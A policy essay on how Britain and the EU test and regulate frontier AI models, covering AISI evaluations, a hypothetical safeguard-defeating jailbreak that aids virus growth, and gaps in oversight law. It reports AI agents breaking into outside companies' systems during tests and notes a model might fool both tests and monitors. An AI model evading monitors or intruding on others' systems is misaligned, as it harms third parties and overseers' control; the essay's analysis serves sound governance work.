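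The evaluator can also test again after release, because a new jailbreak, a better set of tools or an update to the model may make an old result irrelevant. AISI doesn't have the staff to repeat every test, so it would have to retest only after major changes. Retesting is also less useful for models with published weights, because nobody can withdraw them.

The third reply is to rely less on tests. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that pre-deployment evaluation is necessary but should not be the main way to control models. It would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them after release, handling incidents, and repeatedly deciding whether to keep the models in use. A developer could combine the evidence from these measures in a safety case, which AISI describes as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

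Combining imperfect checks can help a great deal. If a test misses 30% of dangerous models and later monitoring also misses 30%, the two together miss only 9%, provided their mistakes are independent. The mistakes may not be independent, because a model that can fool a test may be able to fool a monitor too.

Monitoring also works best for harms that start small. A company can notice a few fraudulent transactions and shut down the agent responsible, but if a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, finding out afterwards is too late. Testing models before they are deployed therefore matters most for the dangers where wrongly judging a model safe would do the most damage.

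### The letter to the prime minister

AISI has become less confident that anyone can keep more capable models under control. On 29 November 2026 its two directors sent a warning to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, who published it the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) says that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The directors wrote that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

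The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". If that is right, an evaluation that finds no problems with today's model and its safeguards tells us little about whether the same safeguards will work on the model's successor.

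The letter is a forecast, and no single evaluation could establish it. But it comes from the people who run AISI, which has tested unreleased models from more companies than almost anyone else. Some of AISI's results also fit the forecast, such as its finding that GPT-6 Astra depends less on written reasoning than its predecessor did.

Some of the letter's caution was lost within a day. The Straits Times' article attributes to AISI the statement that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the committee hearing at which the prime minister discussed the letter. There, those words are Burnham's own comment, made just after he read aloud a passage that calls it "highly uncertain" how far the process will go.

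## What should happen when a public evaluator finds a danger?

Suppose AISI is testing a model that its developer plans to launch in a week. The testers find a jailbreak that gets past every safeguard, and the model then gives a trained biologist useful help with growing a dangerous virus. The developer can block that jailbreak in two days, but a reworded version might still work, and a proper repair would take a month. The developer thinks its account monitoring would catch anyone who tried the attack, so it wants to launch on time and finish the repair afterwards.

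The company may be right. Whether anyone can overrule it depends on the evaluator's legal position.

### Advice, publicity, orders and certificates

In Britain today, the company decides what happens. AISI can describe the attack within hours, and a willing company can respond almost as fast, as OpenAI did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But in this case the quick fix isn't enough, and the company doesn't want to wait for the slow one. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but can't compel it to. Ministers could do little more than phone the chief executive. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Whittaker in *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

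If the evaluator has a duty to publish, the company still decides, but it knows the public will soon learn of the hole in its safeguards, which might be enough to win a delay. In 2024 a Commons committee wanted AISI to name the models it had tested before release and summarise the results, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. However, announcing an unfixed hole would alert attackers that there is one to find. It would also give a law firm that uses the model to draft contracts little reason to cancel its subscription, because the virus threatens its staff no more than anyone else. Publicity works better for flaws that hurt the buyer, such as an agent that attackers can hijack.

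A regulator could order the company to postpone the launch. It would need the power to do so temporarily, because a full investigation might take months. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, can ground a type of aircraft with an emergency order and work out the details later. The AI company could appeal, but it could not release the model in the meantime. The outcome would depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. The regulator would probably lose if it had to prove that criminals will find a reworded jailbreak, but the company might never be able to launch any model if it had to prove that they won't.

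The regulator could also leave the testing to accredited private firms and require a certificate from one of them before a company launches a model. The tester already has the model, so it can refuse the certificate the same week it finds a danger, and the government needs fewer specialists of its own. But a company that dislikes the result may look for a more lenient tester. The regulator can help prevent this by assigning the testers and making them report every failed test.

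Private certifiers can also miss the problems they are supposed to catch. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a private German firm, had certified the company's quality system under EU rules for years without discovering the fraud. It had checked procedures but not tested the implants.

| Arrangement | Who decides on the launch | Likely speed | If the company disagrees |
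|---|---|---|---|
| Institute that only advises | Company | Hours for the warning; the company sets the pace of the fix | It launches |
| Body that publishes results | Company, under public pressure | Days | It launches and publishes its own account |
| Regulator that can restrict release | Regulator | Days for a temporary order; months for a final one | It waits while it appeals |
| Regulator with accredited testers | Tester first, then the regulator | Days | It appeals, or shops around if the rules let it |

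### Why a careful company might launch anyway

A company can disagree with the evaluator without being reckless. Suppose a month's delay would cost the company £200 million in lost sales and its customers another £50 million. Suppose also that launching with the weakness carries a 1% chance of an outbreak that does £50 billion of damage, and that repairing it first would remove that risk.

The expected damage to society is 1% of £50 billion, or £500 million, twice the total cost of waiting. But a court could take no more from the company than it owns. If that is £10 billion, the company's expected loss from an outbreak is £100 million, half of what the delay would cost it. The company would therefore do better to launch, even though everyone else would be better off if it waited.

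These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate the 1% with much confidence, but the gap between the company's interests and the public's doesn't depend on the exact figures. Making companies fully liable would only narrow the gap, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

The same calculation shows why regulators find such decisions hard. In 99 of 100 cases like this one, the model would have launched without causing an outbreak. Each time, the company could say that the regulator had cost it £200 million for nothing, and the regulator could not prove otherwise.

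### What the European Commission can do

The EU has a regulator that can restrict models, but companies don't need its approval to launch one. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU) and report serious incidents. The Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

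The office normally starts by asking the company for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The company has to provide access, which can include the source code.

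The Commission can then tell the company to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may talk to the company first, and it can make any of the company's promises binding.

A company that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores one of these demands faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has to show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

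These steps would be hard to complete in a week. In the virus case, the model would probably launch on Monday, and the Commission would then have to decide whether to restrict a product that people were already using. The threat of a fine might persuade the company to wait, but only if it expected the Commission to treat the launch as a breach. If AISI's agreement with the company allowed it to share the finding, AISI could warn the AI Office, and the finding could then have legal consequences in the EU but not in the UK.

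### The dispute over research

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. The summer's incidents, in which agents broke into outside companies' systems, happened during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers reached, although the EU insisted that its rules already gave regulators the tools they needed. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were still disputing the extent of those powers.

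OpenAI would seem to have the better claim to the exemption for the attack on Hugging Face, because an unreleased model ran most of the agents involved. Companies also need some freedom to test for dangerous behavior, and they might run fewer tests if every alarming laboratory result created legal trouble.

The weaker argument on the other side is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were real. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't describe an accidental break-in very well. A better argument is that companies that make the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Including development would achieve little if everything before the sale were exempt.

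Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public. This matters more each year because companies now use their newest models internally for months of research and coding.

If the exemption is as broad as some lawyers think, the Commission would have no power over a dangerous model in the last week before its launch, when an evaluator's warning would be most useful. The courts may eventually have to decide how broad the exemption is.

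### The first investigations

The Commission was already discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The companies volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed the requests in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, says the requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

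On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies. The cases could open this month, but the decision may slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening a case would not mean that either company had broken the law.

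If a case opens at all, it will be about five months after the Hugging Face attack. Some of that delay comes from using new powers for the first time. The companies may also have another defence, because the attack happened in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A refusal to answer the October requests would be much easier to punish.

### Ten gaps in British law

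Britain has no equivalent powers. In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework and made recommendations on each. The table shows how these gaps apply to the virus case.

| Gap | Effect in the virus case |
|---|---|
| No definition of harms and acceptable risks | Nobody can say whether the weakness is bad enough to stop a launch |
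| No statutory power to get access to models | AISI might never have seen the model |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The company can announce a repair that nobody has checked |
| Too few controls on training, internal use and containment | Staff may have been using the model for months |
| No proof of safety required before release | AISI has to show danger; the company doesn't have to show safety |
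| No compulsory incident reporting | The company could keep quiet about a later attack |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The launch goes ahead if the company insists |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | If the company publishes the weights, nobody can recall them |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Victims may get little compensation |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | An engineer who knows that the repair failed may stay silent |

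The gaps in access, verification and the power to stop a launch are connected. AISI would struggle to use a power to halt releases well if it couldn't see the model. A right of access would not have changed the outcome here, because AISI already had the model. Verification matters most on Wednesday, when the company says it has blocked the jailbreak. Someone independent needs to try reworded versions of the jailbreak before the launch, with enough access and time to do it.

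The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, using evidence from researchers rather than leaving the final decision to scientists. That seems right, because AISI's staff can estimate how much a model helps a biologist, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should tolerate in exchange for a useful product.

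The committee also thinks closing individual gaps won't be enough. It suggests combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A duty to prevent harm would adapt to new dangers better than a list of banned abilities, but a company might not learn what the duty required until a court ruled, possibly after the harm had occurred.

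The Ada Lovelace Institute had reached a similar conclusion in July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute praised AISI's technical ability but said AISI was disconnected from regulatory action. It called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for a public release and intervene when it identified harm. Such a regulator could let the virus model launch only for vetted customers until the repair was ready, which is often better than a complete ban.

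A year earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed tests for any future AI bill, including whether it says who decides what "safe" means. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reports that the institute wanted the industry brought into line with aviation and pharmaceuticals. The committee listed the missing definition of "safe" first among the gaps it identified, so little seems to have changed since then.

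In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new, broader oversight body covering the entire AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. This body would also deal with matters like discrimination by an automated hiring tool. With so much to do, it might be less prepared to handle a dispute over one frontier model within a week.

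### What the government has agreed to

The British government has promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but has not accepted that it needs a power to stop a launch. In September, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient after the Hugging Face attack. Later that month the government rejected a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers supported, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

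The fullest statement of its position came on 12 October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control over autonomous systems. They would also look at how companies could report serious incidents and near misses. Reporting near misses would be useful, because most of what the public knows about the summer's incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them. But the bill is mainly about the security of essential services, so it isn't an obvious way to stop a developer from launching a model.

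Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. In the virus case, the company thinks it can control the risks. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that early laws protecting child factory workers achieved little until Parliament created inspectors to enforce them in 1833. Britain now has the opposite problem with frontier AI, because it employs more than a hundred technical experts but has no law for them to enforce.

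The AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to help the industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of the speech, said that AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

By early December the government had not committed to the regulator the Ada Lovelace Institute wants. Governments normally reply to Commons committees within two months, so an answer to the ten gaps is due around mid-January 2027. Ministers have put more emphasis on Britain's presidency of the G20 next year. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the presidency could help secure global guardrails, but only with the United States and China on board. The committee noted that companies based in those two countries develop most advanced models. An international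 deal would therefore reach more developers than a British law could, but it would take much longer to negotiate and may never happen.

### Should the evaluator also be the regulator?

In a briefing, the campaign group ControlAI proposes to solve the problem by making AISI itself the regulator, with the authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models. The people who found the weakness could then stop the launch the same day. A separate regulator would have to read the evidence, perhaps repeat part of the test, and find its own experts in a field with few of them.

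The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, takes the opposite view. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that making AISI a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted partner of the companies, and that AISI should instead support third-party assessments. OpenAI might have shown AISI less of GPT-5's safeguards if AISI could have used what it learned to block the product.

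Separating evaluation from regulation may also help scientists to be frank. An evaluator that only reports evidence can say that a danger is 30% likely. If its scientists also had to defend a ban in court, they might mention only what they could prove. A regulator that has already approved a model also has a reason not to find out that it made a mistake.

Aviation has decades of experience with this question. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the FAA makes and enforces the rules. Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the FAA, which is part of the department. The board can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline, but it has the legal power to demand evidence, and it publishes its findings. The department must reply in writing to each of the board's recommendations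 within 90 days. To encourage frankness, the law bars people who sue over an accident from using the board's conclusions in court.

Even this system can be very slow. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing 230 people. That December the board recommended that aircraft have systems to keep the vapour in their tanks from igniting. The FAA did not issue a final rule until 2008.

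Giving one agency both the evidence and the power to act doesn't guarantee action either. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the plane three days later, after many other countries had done so. The FAA had also relied on Boeing employees for much of the original safety approval.

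The comparison is imperfect because accident investigators usually start with wreckage, so nobody can deny that something went wrong, while an AI evaluator often has to warn about a disaster that hasn't happened. A 90-day deadline would also be too long for someone who has only a week to act. Still, the board's record suggests that an evaluator doesn't need the power to give orders if it has a legal right to evidence and a regulator that must respond to it, both of which AISI lacks.

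For AI, the regulator could have 48 hours after AISI reports a serious weakness to delay, restrict or allow the launch, and a named official would have to give reasons in writing. Parliament could go further and make the most serious reports trigger an automatic two-week pause unless the regulator lifted it. That would protect the public against a slow regulator, but it would give AISI some of the power that separating it from the regulator was meant to withhold, and companies would treat it partly as a regulator. It is probably better to start with the written reply. If regulators regularly missed the deadline, there would be a strong case for adding the automatic pause.

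### Delay and the advantage of large companies

The most common objection to any public gatekeeper is that it delays useful products. These delays can do real harm. If a model would help doctors diagnose patients correctly, some people will suffer because it arrived a month late, without ever knowing that the delay was the reason.

A gatekeeper can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A $2 million compliance cost would be less than 0.02% of the $12 billion that Anthropic spent last year, but 10% of the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million. Large companies can also afford lobbyists to shape the rules. Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI* summarises a 2024 House of Lords report that warned that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them. The Lords wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of its AI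 policy and to improve governance and transparency at AISI to guard against capture by industry.

The best reply is to require approval for only a few models and to decide quickly. The EU already reserves its strictest duties mainly for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which few start-ups can afford. A British law could set a similar threshold, pay for the tests with public money and let a launch go ahead if the regulator missed its deadline. Drug regulation gives some reason to think this could work. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for targets on speed, and its reviews became much faster. But a deadline can make reviewers rush, so it works only if the regulator has enough staff.

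A computing threshold will not stay accurate for long. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a model below the threshold may soon have the ability that alarmed evaluators in a model above it. The regulator would need the power to add such models by name, as the Commission already can, and some of them will come from small companies.

Holding back one company's model also does little to limit the danger from other developers' models. AISI's tests suggest that some open models are only months behind the closed ones. If that gap persists, a halt in the virus case would give the public a few months before somebody published the weights of a model with similar abilities. Those months could still be very valuable if the government used them to prepare, for instance by getting companies that make DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences.
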